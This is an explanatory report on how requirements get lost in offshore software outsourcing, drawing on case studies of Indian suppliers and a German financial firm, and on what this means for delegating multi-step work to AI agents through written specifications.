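# Requirements Loss in Offshore Software Outsourcing and What It Shows About Delegating to AI Agents

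## How software work is handed over in writing and how intent gets lost

Offshore software outsourcing means paying a separate company in another country to build or maintain software. The client is the organisation that wants the work done and will judge the result. The supplier (many studies say "vendor") is the company that does the work. A requirement is something the finished software must do, such as print a list every morning, or a limit it must respect, such as finishing in under a minute. The specification is the written statement of the requirements that the supplier works from. A handoff occurs each time one party passes work to the next, mainly through documents or files.

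Some of what a client wants tends to get lost before the work is delivered. This is requirements loss, and it usually leads to rework, where people redo work because the first result did not match what the client wanted. Researchers have studied where this happens in offshore projects and what fixes it for about three decades. The same question now applies to AI agents, because people have begun to hand them multi-step work, also mostly through written instructions.

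"Offshore" and "outsourced" mean different things. In a paper in Mäkiö, Betz and Stephan's *Offshoring of Software Development* (2007), Westner and Strahringer count work as offshored when it moves to an organisation in another country, even if that organisation is the client's own subsidiary. Outsourcing usually requires a contract with an outside company. The difference affects how to read the evidence, because some studies mix the two and a subsidiary's staff have different reasons to speak up or keep quiet than a contractor's staff do.

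### Coding went abroad and specification stayed

Indian software outsourcing began with programmers travelling to clients abroad. Dossani and Kenney (2008), in *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering*, date it to 1974, when the American mainframe maker Burroughs asked its Indian sales agent, Tata Consultancy Services, for programmers to install system software for a client in the United States. In the 1980s, Unix and workstations let programmers write software without access to the client's machine. A programmer's "only raw material, apart from a workstation, was a specified software system", and programmers did not need to know what kind of application they were supporting. Indian firms began to do all the coding in India, while their foreign partners kept the design and specification. The share of the Indian industry's staff working in India rose from 10% in 1988 to 71%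 in 2004.

So the handover document came at the point where contact with the client ended. According to market shares that Dossani and Kenney collected, India had 16.4% of world spending on application development in 2003 but under 1% of spending on consulting, which included system design and understanding what clients required. Cost also encouraged this division of work. *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, a task force report by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi for the Association for Computing Machinery, says the trade grew partly because companies reorganised work so that they could send out the routine parts.

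The division has become less strict since. Programming fell from 90% of Indian software exports in 1995 to 60% about a decade later, as research and product development grew. India now sells over $220 billion of software services abroad in a year, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025-26* (2026). That category is broader than software in the ordinary sense. The Reserve Bank of India's survey for the previous year found that about a third of the total was engineering and business-process work such as bookkeeping, and that suppliers delivered 90.7% of the total off-site. Older figures call for more caution. Dossani and Kenney show that American and Indian statistics contradict each other on the same trade, and Aspray and colleagues warn that almost all estimates of offshoring's extent relied on reports from consulting firms.

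### One requirement and five places to lose it

In an invented example, a clerk in the accounts office of a building equipment rental company asks for "a report of late customers". She wants to read it each morning before she starts making phone calls. Her manager turns the request into a two-page specification and sends it to a supplier abroad. The supplier's team lead uses it to write a ticket (a short task description) for a developer. The developer writes the program, and a tester checks it against the ticket. Six weeks later the report arrives, having passed every test, but the clerk cannot use it.

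Maybe nobody ever settled what the clerk wanted. She uses the word "late" in two senses and has never had to choose between them. A customer who has paid half an invoice is late when she is collecting money, but not when she is deciding who may still rent on credit.

A requirement can also get lost because the office knew it but did not write it down. When a customer disputes an invoice, the accounts staff type a D in the comment field and do not call that customer until the dispute is over. They have done this for years and would not think of it as a requirement. Because nobody wrote it down, the finished report includes eleven customers whom the clerk must not call.

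The supplier may also interpret a written requirement differently from the client. The specification includes the phrase "customers with invoices unpaid after 30 days", and the manager counts the 30 days from the due date, while the team lead counts from the day the invoice was sent. Both are ordinary ways to count, so neither thinks to ask.

A requirement that gets through all of this can still be lost later. The specification excludes anyone who owes less than $50. The team lead understands this but does not include it in the ticket when she splits up the work. The developer never sees it, and neither does the tester, whose checks are based on the same ticket. The program can therefore pass every test and still lack something the client explicitly asked for.

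Finally, what the client wants can change after everyone has understood it. In the fourth week, the finance director moves the limit from 30 days to 45. The manager mentions this in an internal meeting, but nobody sends the vendor a revised specification, so the vendor delivers software that correctly applies the old 30-day limit.

The division into five points is this report's own, and it allows findings from different studies to be compared. A real loss can belong to two of the points at once. The points are separate because they need different remedies, even though the clerk sees a wrong list in every case and a researcher who counts hours of rework sees no difference either. Another sentence in the specification would have dealt with the letter D in the comment field, but adding sentences would not have helped while the clerk had not made up her mind.

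### Telling an unsettled want from an ambiguous sentence

An unsettled want and an ambiguous sentence are easy to confuse, because in both cases the supplier builds something defensible and the client says it is wrong. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, offers a way to tell them apart. The paper combines accounts of misunderstanding from nine fields, among them linguistics, cognitive psychology and communication engineering, into eleven mechanisms. It defines a misunderstanding as a gap between the meaning a speaker sought to communicate, $M$, and the meaning the listener reconstructed, $\widehat{M}$. The gap counts when

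$$d(M,\widehat{M}) \geq \tau,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two meanings and $\tau$ is the point at which the difference would change what the listener does, concludes or commits to. Whether anyone notices the gap plays no part in the definition. A supplier who counts from the wrong day has misunderstood even if the clerk never finds out.

Abbaschian uses the term Encoding Ambiguity for cases where a speaker has a settled meaning but the words allow two readings, and the listener takes the wrong one. In the paper's notation (simplified here), an expression $x$ is ambiguous when $p(x \mid m_1) > 0$ and $p(x \mid m_2) > 0$, that is, when a speaker could have used those words for either meaning. The example is the 1977 collision of two aircraft at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A captain radioed in fog that he was "at takeoff", meaning that his aircraft had begun its takeoff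 run, but the controller thought he was waiting at the takeoff position.

With Intent Underspecification, the problem starts earlier, in $M$ itself, which is still vague or unstable when the speaker begins to put it into words. For example, a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed but cannot say what was, then asks for a telephone call to the client, and after that for a short summary for a meeting. This case differs from Tenerife in whether any wording would have worked. A different phrase would have conveyed the captain's meaning, but the manager did not yet have a message to convey.

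In the invented case, someone could ask the client, "From the due date or the invoice date?" An immediate answer suggests that only the sentence was ambiguous. Hesitation, or a different answer later, suggests that the client had not decided what they wanted. The test is weaker after delivery, because a client who asks for something new on seeing the first version may never have known what they wanted, or may have changed their mind. Abbaschian's criterion requires two signs together, repeated reformulation and an inability to say what was wanted when asked directly. Only the second helps distinguish these cases, and project records seldom preserve it.

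The taxonomy covers some of the five points better than others. The letter D is a fair example of what Abbaschian calls Common-Ground Overestimation, where a speaker acts as though the listener has knowledge they lack. The $50 limit fits less well, because the analysis treats a chain as a series of two-party exchanges and leaves aside how errors build up along it. Abbaschian does sketch a hypothetical chain in which a head of state's vague instruction passes through two AI assistants and reaches a defence minister as an urgent order, with no chance at any step to check the interpretation. The finance director's change of mind is not a misunderstanding under this definition, because the original meaning was conveyed correctly.

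The scheme is also untested. Five of the paper's nine cases are constructed, including the one about the account, and Abbaschian states that the cases illustrate the taxonomy but do not validate it. To validate it, independent coders would need to sort the same cases and report how often they agreed. The distinction is still useful here for separating two kinds of loss that look alike from outside, even if the count of eleven turns out to be wrong.

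### What delegating to an AI agent looks like

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Delegating to one resembles a very small outsourcing contract. A person types a request, often a few sentences long, and the agent may also have a standing file of instructions about the project. The agent searches the existing code, forms a plan, edits files, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again, usually without a person approving each step. It may pass parts of the job to other agents, with instructions it writes itself. It then returns the changed files and a summary, and the person decides whether to accept them. If the accounts manager gave the late-customers report to an agent, the agent might write both the ticket and the tests, and the work might take an afternoon instead of six weeks. But the clerk would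 still be undecided, and nobody would have mentioned the letter D. How closely an agent otherwise resembles an offshore supplier differs from one point of loss to the next.

### How researchers studied offshore work

Most of the evidence on offshore requirements comes from asking people. In a case study, researchers follow one project or a handful, interview staff (ideally at both the client and the vendor) and read the documents. In a survey, they send managers a questionnaire and look for answers that tend to occur together, such as detailed specifications and satisfied clients. Some studies use project logs of defects, change requests and messages. Experiments are rare because hardly any company will pay for the same system twice so that a researcher can vary the specification.

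Counts of the literature support this. Westner and Strahringer found 36 relevant publications from 1996 to 2006, half of them from 2006. Eleven used case studies, four used surveys, four used interviews and sixteen gathered no data. *Topics and Treatments in Global Software Engineering Research* (Raza, MacDonell and Clear, 2013) classified 275 papers on software work spread across countries, all published within eighteen months. The field had grown a great deal, but interviews, surveys, field studies and case studies still dominated, and the review noted an absence of experimentation.

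Small samples are the obvious weakness of this research. *A Survey on the State of the Practice in Distributed Software Development* (2013), a study of how companies divide work among sites, rests on twelve interviews with people the researchers could reach through personal contacts. Three of the four who spoke about custom software came from one company. The researchers acknowledge that the sample cannot support statistical claims and that the interviewers left some terms undefined, which created ambiguities.

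Studies with larger samples have a different weakness, in what they measure. *Factors that Affect Software Systems Development Project Outcomes* (McLeod and MacDonell, 2011) reviewed a decade of empirical research on software projects in general, offshore or not, and found that large surveys were the most common design. Many studies left "project outcome" undefined, although the people involved in a project judge it by different standards. The late-customers report passes the supplier's tests but fails the clerk who uses it, so a survey response would depend on which standard the respondent had in mind. Very few studies measure requirements loss itself. Instead they measure satisfaction, cost, delay or rework, and the loss has to be inferred from those.

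The research also has gaps in what it covers. Most of the papers that Raza and colleagues classified examined whole organisations or relations between them, and few looked at groups or individuals. This limits their use here, because a sentence gets dropped between a particular team lead and a particular developer. The papers did not treat the stages of a project separately, so it is hard to say at which handoff a loss occurred. The United States and India were by far the most studied pair of countries, appearing together 67 times against 23 for the United States and China, so some findings about offshore work may apply only to that pair.

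The case studies describe how the trouble came about, which large surveys mostly do not. McLeod and MacDonell found them an especially important source on the circumstances that shape a project. This matters for learning about AI agents because a finding can carry over to them only if the mechanism behind it is also present there. Suppose a study reports less rework where one of the supplier's engineers sat in the client's office. The engineer may have picked up habits that nobody had written down, like the letter D. In that case the finding should hold for agents, since an agent new to the company has not picked them up either. Or the engineer's presence may have made colleagues back home less afraid to ask questions, and then the finding depends on a fear that an agent may not have. The correlation would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

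A case study can at least report which story the participants told, but this is still an interpretation, usually by people who knew how the project had ended. With agents, a researcher can check more directly by giving an agent the same task many times, with and without the sentence about disputed invoices, and counting how often the wrong customers appear on the list.

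## The case for fuller written specifications

The obvious remedy for requirements loss is to write requirements down more fully and more exactly. Defenders of this view claim that a supplier can do good work without learning the client's business, as long as someone who knows the business has already turned that knowledge into instructions. Their argument does not require a document to contain everything the client knows.

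The manager who wanted the list of late customers could have written, "List every customer with an invoice unpaid more than 30 days after its due date. Ignore any invoice with a D in the comment field." The extra words might have taken a minute. A developer could then have built the list correctly without knowing that D stands for a dispute, or why the staff stop calling during one. The list would have left out the eleven customers whom the clerk must not call, and it would have counted the 30 days from the due date.

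### Direction in place of education

The economist Harold Demsetz wrote in 1988 that "direction substitutes for education," meaning that people can be told what to do instead of being taught enough to work it out themselves. *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm* (Conner and Prahalad, 1996) calls this knowledge substitution and builds a theory around differences in what individuals know. Because people can only learn so much, one person's instructions can stand in for knowledge that another would otherwise have to absorb. The theory assumes that nobody cheats. A precise instruction therefore does more than protect the client against a dishonest supplier, because an honest and capable one needs it too.

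Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, applied the idea to offshore work. An outsourced software project needs knowledge of the client's business, which is mostly held by the client, and knowledge of how to build software, which is mostly held by the supplier. The client can teach the supplier its business so that the supplier can write the main requirements itself. Or the client can write the requirements, and sometimes even the design, so that the supplier has much less to learn. Both take client time that does not appear on the supplier's bill. The case for fuller specifications is strongest where writing them takes less of that time than teaching would.

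Conner and Prahalad used the idea to explain why firms exist, when people could simply contract with one another. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction, look at the result and then give the next one. A client who sends a specification abroad has to give most of the instructions in advance. Dibbern and colleagues extend the idea to offshore contracts in a footnote, suggesting that a specification can also count as direction for the later stages of a project. That seems fair, but a document can't adjust to results as a manager can.

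### What fixed prices and process certificates assume

Under a fixed-price contract the supplier delivers the software for an agreed sum and absorbs any overrun, while under a time-and-materials contract the client pays for the hours worked. A fixed price makes sense only if the specification is nearly complete, so that both sides can tell what the sum will buy. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, an analysis of 93 projects by a leading Indian supplier, found that uncertainty about requirements was among the factors that significantly explained the choice of contract. *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing* cites earlier evidence that fixed prices suit small development efforts, which are also the easiest to describe in full.

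Fixed-price projects can go well for reasons other than the written specification. *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* argues that suppliers put their better-trained staff on these projects because they can lose money on them. Some fixed prices are also set without a clear specification. According to RE Magazine, a periodical for requirements specialists, suppliers often accept limits on time and budget although the requirements are vague, and experienced ones raise their offers to cover the risk. The client then pays for the missing detail even if it causes no trouble.

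Process certification depends on a similar assumption. The best-known scheme was the Capability Maturity Model, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It describes 18 areas of practice, such as peer review and coordination between groups, and sorts them into five levels. By 2007 India had more firms at level 5, the highest, than any other country. A certificate is evidence that a supplier plans, checks and records its work in a disciplined way, but not that its staff know anything about renting out building equipment. So it should reassure a client most when the client mainly needs written instructions carried out carefully.

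### What the offshore evidence supports

The most detailed figures on certified processes come from Ramasubbu, Mithas and colleagues (2008), in *Work Dispersion, Process-Based Learning and Offshore Software Development Performance*. They studied 42 fixed-price projects that one level-5 firm carried out for American clients, splitting the work between a centre in the United States and one in India. An independent agency had picked the projects at random for an audit, so the firm could not offer only its successes. The researchers measured quality as the amount of code per problem that customers reported during acceptance testing and the warranty period. This measure is closer to requirements loss than a satisfaction score is, although it counts ordinary bugs as well as misread requirements.

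Dividing the work more evenly between the two centres went with worse results. A 1% rise in the researchers' index of dispersion went with about 0.7% lower productivity and 1.5% lower quality. Effort spent on the process itself went with better results. If $P$ is the share of a project's effort that went into defining, adapting and applying its process, and $Q$ is quality, the fitted relationship is

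$$\frac{Q_2}{Q_1} = \left(\frac{P_2}{P_1}\right)^{0.551}.$$

Doubling the share goes with about 47% more code per reported problem. It also goes with roughly 8% higher productivity (an exponent of 0.105), but the statistical support for that gain is weak. Ramasubbu and colleagues add that some harm from dispersion remained even at this firm.

Two other results in the same study complicate the case for fuller specifications. First, the share of effort spent on early work, such as gathering requirements and negotiating their priority, had no statistically significant association with either productivity or quality. With only 42 projects, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and hours spent on early work are a poor guide to how exact the resulting document was. Second, when the researchers added the time that teams spent analysing what had happened on the project and acquiring skills,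 the effect of process on productivity shrank to almost nothing and its effect on quality fell from 0.551 to 0.461. Much of the benefit of process seems to have come through people learning, which is closer to training them than to giving them instructions.

According to Dibbern and colleagues, Gopal, Mukhopadhyay and Krishnan (2002) found that an offshore supplier's effort, elapsed time and rework depended partly on whether the project used standardised processes and how experienced the supplier's staff were. This supports the view that discipline matters to rework. But a team can follow a standard process well and still work from a two-page specification that omits a requirement. Yadav, Adya and colleagues, in *Control, Process Facilitation, and Requirements Change in Offshore Requirements Analysis*, cite the same 2002 study in support of the other side, noting that early requirements gathering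 often falls short and that offshore teams may have to keep talking to the client to find out what has changed.

Bhat, Gupta and Murthy (2006), in *Overcoming Requirements Engineering Challenges*, used case studies from an Indian services firm to trace the root causes of conflicts over requirements between clients and suppliers. All three worked at Infosys and describe their organisation as having high process maturity, so a mature process evidently did not prevent these conflicts. According to Yadav and colleagues, one difficulty the article identifies is that a client's IT department and its business side may want different things. If the IT department writes the specification, the supplier can follow it exactly and still not deliver what the business side wants. More detail might expose the disagreement sooner, but only if both groups read the document. The article also gives the supplier's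 view, and a supplier's staff notice the client's confusion more easily than their own.

Surveys do little to distinguish requirements problems caused by thin documents from those with other causes. In *Requirements engineering issues causing software development outsourcing failure*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) asked outsourcing professionals to accept or reject nine categories of requirements problems. Of the 105 whose answers they used, all accepted communication, 95% accepted problems with the requirements themselves, and 93% accepted problems with managing knowledge. These answers show that practitioners recognise each kind of problem, but not how much of it a better document would have prevented.

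### Tests as part of the specification

An acceptance test is a check that the client uses to decide whether to accept the finished work. It can also be the most exact kind of specification, and the supplier can run it without understanding it. For the late-customers list, one test might use a made-up customer whose only invoice is 40 days overdue and marked D. The test passes if this customer does not appear on the list.

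Karl Wiegers and Joy Beatty recommend putting acceptance criteria into the request for proposals in *Specifying Requirements for Outsourced Projects*, published by Modern Analyst. They expect an offshore supplier to build exactly what the client asks for, sometimes without asking any questions, and to leave out whatever the client thought too obvious to write down. Arnold, Corriveau and Shi go further in *Modeling and Validating Requirements using Executable Contracts and Scenarios* and propose writing requirements in a form that a computer can run against the finished program.

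Tests from the client have an advantage over prose when work passes through several hands. A test that the client had written for a customer owing $49 would have exposed the missing $50 limit, even though the ticket left it out. Whoever writes a test for a half-paid invoice must also decide whether that customer belongs on the list, so the clerk would have had to choose between her two senses of "late". This works only if the clerk helps to write the test, because her manager might have filled in an answer without noticing that there was a choice. Tests are no better than prose at catching the letter D, because somebody first has to realise that it is a rule.

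It is hard to say how much rework this saves. The Project Management Institute article *Acceptance test-driven development* describes one case in which rework fell from 60% to 20% of the team's time. That doubled productivity, because the time left for new features rose from 40% to 80%. The case is a practitioner's anecdote with no control group. The customer, a developer and a tester also write the tests together in this method, so the improvement may have come from their conversation rather than from the tests. A client who writes the tests alone and emails them to an offshore team would miss any benefit of that conversation.

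### The price of detail

The main objection to fuller specifications is that somebody has to think of everything in advance. When the clerk makes her own list, she only has to deal with odd cases as they arise. If a customer has two late invoices, one disputed and one not, she decides then whether to call. The writer of a specification has to imagine that case weeks earlier, along with many others that will never happen.

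A little notation makes it clearer when the effort is worthwhile. Suppose contingency $i$ has probability $p_i$ of arising, costs $w_i$ to think of and write down, and costs $r_i$ to put right if the software handles it wrongly. If writing it down prevents the error, it pays to do so when

$$w_i < p_i r_i.$$

Common and expensive contingencies pass easily. Rare, cheap ones fail, and a long enough specification will be full of them.

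In *Requirements for Outsourcing*, the consultant Tom Gilb gives the principle "Too Much is Safer than Too Little" and recommends writing at least a page of background for each requirement. He reports that a director at a telecommunications company defended the practice to his chief executive on the grounds that a typical one-line marketing requirement cost $400,000 to implement. If a page costs $2,000 to write (an invented figure), it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of wasting that $400,000 by half a percentage point. This argument is good for large requirements but weaker for small ones, and even a long specification won't cover a contingency that the writer fails to imagine.

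Gilb also argues that clients badly underestimate how unclear their documents are. He reports that when he asks 20 to 30 people on the same project to write down what a short requirement means, no two answers are identical. When teams check their own requirements, often ones they have already approved, they find about 33 serious defects per 300-word page. He estimates that such checks catch a third of the defects, which would put the true figure at about 100, or one for every three words. That is hard to believe unless the rules for what counts as a defect are very strict. His report that a multinational bank went from 80.4 major defects per page to 11.2 is more informative than the totals themselves. But these defects are violations of writing rules, and Gilb, who teaches the method for a living, gives no matching count of requirements missing from delivered software.

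His figures do show that a specification can get longer without getting fuller. If a page contains dozens of ambiguities, ten more pages of the same quality will contain hundreds. He therefore asks writers to define their terms and put doubtful words in angle brackets to warn the reader, and he wants clients to inspect a sample of the specification before sending it.

Defenders can also deny that the writer must foresee everything at once. Gilb tells clients to record their answer to every supplier question in the specification. He also suggests splitting a project into about 50 deliveries, so that misunderstandings show up early. Both suggestions are sensible, but they give up part of the original claim, because a client who learns from each delivery what the document lacked is relying on exchange with the supplier as well as on writing. Longer specifications also take more work to correct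 when requirements change, as when the finance director moves the limit to 45 days. In Yadav and colleagues' survey of 115 professionals at 45 Indian suppliers, respondents saw changing requirements as harmful to the success of requirements analysis.

### Spec-driven development with agents

The same argument has come back with AI agents. In early 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for asking an assistant for software in conversation, accepting what feels right and requesting changes until satisfied. Spec-driven development responds to the trouble this causes in teams. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso et al., 2026) describes the specification as a contract between people and agents. The team keeps it under version control, like code, and agents derive the code, tests and documentation from it.

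Work starts with a goal, such as showing the accounts office whom to call about late payment. An agent can then write the first draft of the specification. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recommends asking for the smallest specification that would let another agent build the software safely. The draft should include assumptions, edge cases, acceptance criteria, open questions and a list of what the software will not do, and the agent should mark which claims a test could check. For the late-customers list, "the 30 days run from the due date" ought to appear among the assumptions. (An offshore supplier's implementation proposal does a similar job.)

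A second agent then checks the draft for contradictions, vague terms, missing failure cases and any way to meet every written criterion while defeating the purpose. The person reads the draft and the objections, settles the open questions and corrects any errors. An agent writes the code and tests only after these corrections. A reviewer then compares the result with the specification instead of having to reconstruct what the person wanted from an unsaved chat.

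This means the manager no longer has to think of the half-paid invoice herself, because the drafting agent may raise it. She only has to answer, and recognising a gap is usually easier than finding one. But an agent can raise only what it has some reason to suspect. It might ask about the D's if it sees the customer records, but the manager's request alone would not prompt the question. The word "contract" is also too strong, because a supplier that departs from a fixed-price specification may lose money, while an agent that does so loses nothing.

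There is almost no evidence that spec-driven development improves results. Díaz and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, no peer-reviewed study has measured its effects, and they based their own account mainly on vision papers, practitioners' reports and tool documentation. To describe the problem it is meant to solve, they cite a report by the analytics company Faros AI, based on more than 10,000 developers, that associated AI adoption with 98% more merged changes but also with 91% more time spent reviewing them and 9% more defects per developer. These figures suggest that checking has become the bottleneck, but they do not show that specifications would reduce the time it takes, and specifications take time to read too. Benchmarks that give agents deliberately incomplete instructions are more relevant to whether specifications help, but they mostly measure what an agent does about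 a gap and leave out the effort a person would have needed to fill it beforehand.

### Whether a middling amount costs least

The O'Reilly essay makes a more careful claim than Gilb's. It argues that total effort is lowest somewhere between no specification and a full formal one. Without a specification, a person has to review and correct the work repeatedly, while a full formal specification takes a lot of effort before work starts. The essay supports this claim with reasoning but offers no data.

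Let $s$ be the amount of specification, $W(s)$ the cost of producing it and $R(s)$ the cost of reviewing and correcting what comes back. The total is

$$T(s) = W(s) + R(s).$$

If $W$ rises and $R$ falls, the minimum lies in the middle only when the first additions to the specification save more than they cost and the last ones save less. That is likely if people write down the most valuable things first, because the later additions will then cover contingencies too rare and cheap to be worth writing down. But the claim that the minimum lies in the middle is weak, because almost any sensible practice falls between no specification and a complete formal one. It gives a manager little help in deciding whether to write three sentences or three pages.

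It is also unclear which way agents move the minimum. They make drafting easier, which favours more specification, and they make rebuilding easier, which favours less. If $w_i$ and $r_i$ both fell by nine tenths, the condition $w_i < p_i r_i$ would pick out the same contingencies as before. But someone still has to judge whether the document, or the finished software, matches what the client wants, and a page is often quicker to judge than a program. Agents also don't reduce the damage done before anyone notices a mistake. If the clerk phones a customer in the middle of a dispute, fixing the list by lunchtime doesn't help that customer. Both are reasons to write more than the ease of producing code would suggest.

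A better argument for stopping short of the maximum is that too much text does harm, which would be true even if writing it took no effort. The essay cites work by the database company Chroma, which found that models become less reliable as their input grows, even on simple tasks. Old plans and superseded criteria make this worse, because an agent may try to follow them together with the current ones. Past some point, then, $R(s)$ starts to rise again. The essay recommends shrinking the specification once working code and tests exist, and keeping mainly what code expresses badly, such as the business reason for a rule or something the software must never do. This is the opposite of the usual offshore advice to keep adding. Newer models may, however, tolerate more text than the ones the essay was written about.

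The essay's most practical advice is to vary the amount of specification with the work. Data transformations and links between systems deserve more, because their correct behaviour is easy to state and test. Exploratory work deserves less, and the author would set limits for it but leave the outcome open. Chains of agents need the most, because each agent treats the previous one's output as correct, so a small misreading can grow. By this scheme, most of the late-customers list deserves a precise specification with tests, but the meaning of "late" should stay open at least until the clerk has seen a first version and found out which customers she expected to be on it.

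## The case that the missing part is knowledge only the client has

The advice to write more works only if someone at the client can put the missing knowledge into words. Another explanation of requirements loss is that much of this knowledge cannot be put into a document, or only with great effort. Client-specific knowledge is knowledge of one client's systems, rules and habits that general training does not supply, such as what the accounts office means by the letter D. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down, and often without being able to state it fully. If this explanation is right, a capable and honest supplier will still get things wrong, and the client's staff will have to spend time making up for the gap.

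### Six projects from one German financial firm

Dibbern and colleagues wanted to know why some offshore projects save money and others do not, even though the wage difference is large in all of them. They compared six projects that one German financial services company had given to Indian suppliers, three to build software and three to maintain it. All six were similar in size, had started at about the same time and were still running. The researchers chose them with two of the company's top managers, and made sure to include at least two projects with apparently high extra costs and two with low ones. They then held 27 interviews, most about two hours long, with people from the company and its suppliers.

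In this study, an extra cost is any time, effort or money the client spends beyond what it pays the supplier. The four kinds are specification and design, knowledge transfer, control, and coordination. For the late-customers report, writing down that the 30 days run from the due date would be specification. Explaining why nobody calls a customer during a dispute would be knowledge transfer. Checking the finished list would be control, and arranging who does which part and when would be coordination.

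Nobody at the company had tracked these costs. Project managers kept no record of the hours their staff spent helping the supplier, and one manager described 14- to 16-hour days that were left out of every calculation. So the researchers judged the costs from the interviews. Two of them rated each project separately, and the third settled the two cases where they disagreed. As a check, they counted the remarks each project's client staff had made about extra costs. The table gives their ratings and the average number of remarks per client interviewee.

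| Project | Work | Client-specific knowledge needed | Extra costs | Remarks per interviewee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTEND | Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High | 6.5 |
| CORPORATEPAY | Building a billing system for corporate payments | High | High | 6.5 |
| INTERCHANGE | Maintaining a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | 4.7 |
| SUBSIDPAY | Maintaining a customised payment package | Medium to high | Medium to high | 6.0 |
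| CORPACCESS | Maintaining two customer-access applications | Medium | Low | 3.0 |
| WEBPORT | Building a financial web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium | 5.3 |

The ratings rise together in every project except CORPACCESS. The remarks fit less well, because WEBPORT needed the least client-specific knowledge but drew more remarks per person than INTERCHANGE. Some of WEBPORT's costs had little to do with the client's business. For example, its project manager complained of having to track the plan for a supplier that held the highest process certificate.

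The ratings have a weakness too, because the same researchers judged both the knowledge and the costs from the same interviews. A manager who complained a lot about a complicated system could have raised both ratings. With only six projects, one wrong rating would also matter. The interviewees' accounts of how the extra work arose are better evidence than the pattern in the table.

### Knowledge on paper and in people's heads

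FRONTEND was meant to merge two account systems, built over almost 30 years, into one. The client had planned for the supplier to do 60% of the work, but according to a manager on the business side, the supplier ended up doing 30% and the client 70%. The client had expected the Indian engineers to recover the business rules from the old program with their own analysis tools, but the engineers kept needing explanations. The client's staff took over design work that the contract had given to the supplier, and some flew to India to help with testing.

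The old system had an enormous amount of documentation, but it was incomplete. The system also applied business rules that the business unit had forgotten. "Knowledge only the client has" is therefore not quite accurate, because the client had lost some of that knowledge. The rules survived in the code, and a few long-serving employees understood how that code was put together. The project was meant partly to reduce the company's dependence on those employees, but it temporarily increased it.

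The project manager of INTERCHANGE guessed that 60% of the knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads. The project is a fair test of the case for fuller specifications, because the company hired four outside consultants at the start to write detailed ones for the supplier. The client's staff then said little about the effort of specifying but a lot about the effort of teaching. The project manager's German colleagues complained that they had to repeat things a hundred times. The specifications did not remove the need for explaining. They may well have reduced it, but there was no matching project without consultants to compare.

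CORPORATEPAY's managers dealt with the problem by taking back every task except programming. Their teaching and specification costs were moderate, but their coordination and control costs were high. The project manager said that having the supplier's staff in Germany required three more people on the client's side, which "easily" added €600,000, one of the few sums of money the study reports. The case suggests that a client can avoid teaching a supplier its business but then spend a similar amount on supervision.

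Knowledge substitution, in which detailed instructions replace teaching, therefore worked worst where the client most needed it. Dibbern and colleagues say this is because highly specific knowledge is hard to put into words. But they compared offshore projects only with each other. A new employee in Germany would also have needed a lot of help with a 30-year-old system, and the study doesn't show how much.

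### Experience helped, and staff turnover wasted it

CORPACCESS needed a medium amount of client-specific knowledge but had the lowest extra costs, and it was the only project of the six without complaints about quality. The supplier's project leader had already worked on another project for the same company and knew how its applications depended on one another. A colleague who understood the interfaces also joined from that project. The researchers had expected related experience to help most when it involved the same customer, technology and business processes, citing *Where Do Capabilities Come From and How Do They Matter* by Ethiraj, Kale and colleagues (2005).

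Experience probably helped, but CORPACCESS was also unusual in other ways. Most of the work was standard technical upgrades. A domestic supplier had maintained the applications before, so the company may already have done much of the explaining. CORPACCESS was also the only project in which the client paid for hours worked, so the supplier could have billed the hours it spent learning, and the study would not have counted them as extra costs.

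FRONTEND's supplier had also worked for the company before, but on very different projects, and the costs were high anyway. Knowing a client in general seems to help much less than knowing the part of it that the work depends on.

Managers on all three maintenance projects, and on CORPORATEPAY, complained about staff turnover at the supplier. When an engineer left, the client had to teach the replacement the same things. A CORPORATEPAY manager described a key person who had learned a great deal and then left for good. An AI agent without lasting memory is like a supplier whose whole team leaves after each task. But turnover cannot be the main cause of the extra costs. FRONTEND was one of the two most expensive projects for the client, though its supplier reported turnover of 7 to 8% a year, against an Indian average of about 30%.

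### Little sign of cheating

Transaction cost economics has another explanation for why client-specific work is expensive to outsource. It assumes that some suppliers will take advantage of their clients where they can. A supplier that learns one client's habits cannot sell that knowledge to anyone else, so it has a reason to skimp on learning them, and the client has to watch it closely. This explanation predicts the same pattern of costs as the knowledge explanation, so the researchers looked in the interviews for why clients monitored their suppliers.

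The researchers rarely found opportunism. Client staff described the suppliers' engineers as motivated and willing to learn, even on the two projects with the highest costs. The client checked the work closely because the engineers had misunderstood the requirements and kept delivering incorrect work. Staffing was a partial exception. Many engineers came straight from university, and suppliers moved people to other projects without warning the client. SUBSIDPAY's supplier started with experienced staff and then replaced them with less experienced ones. The researchers count this as a possible form of opportunism, although a supplier might call it ordinary personnel management.

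If the problem is mostly honest ignorance, penalties in the contract will do little, because they do not supply the missing knowledge. But the supplier's interviewees were more guarded than the client's, so the study could have missed some opportunism. The client's staff also complained that engineers did not ask questions when they did not understand something, which a lack of knowledge does not explain by itself. Since all six projects went from Germany to India, the researchers could not compare them with projects over a smaller distance.

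### The same software and the same degrees

Leonardi and Bailey (2008), in *Transformational Technologies and the Creation of New Work Practices*, found similar trouble in a company that sent work to its own staff. They studied car-crash simulation and related engineering analysis, not software development. Engineers at a large carmaker's centres in the United States and Mexico sent tasks to a centre the company had opened in India in 2003. All three sites used the same simulation software and the engineers had the same type of degree, so managers in the United States expected a brief request form to be enough, and one compared the arrangement to sending someone a bumper with free postage.

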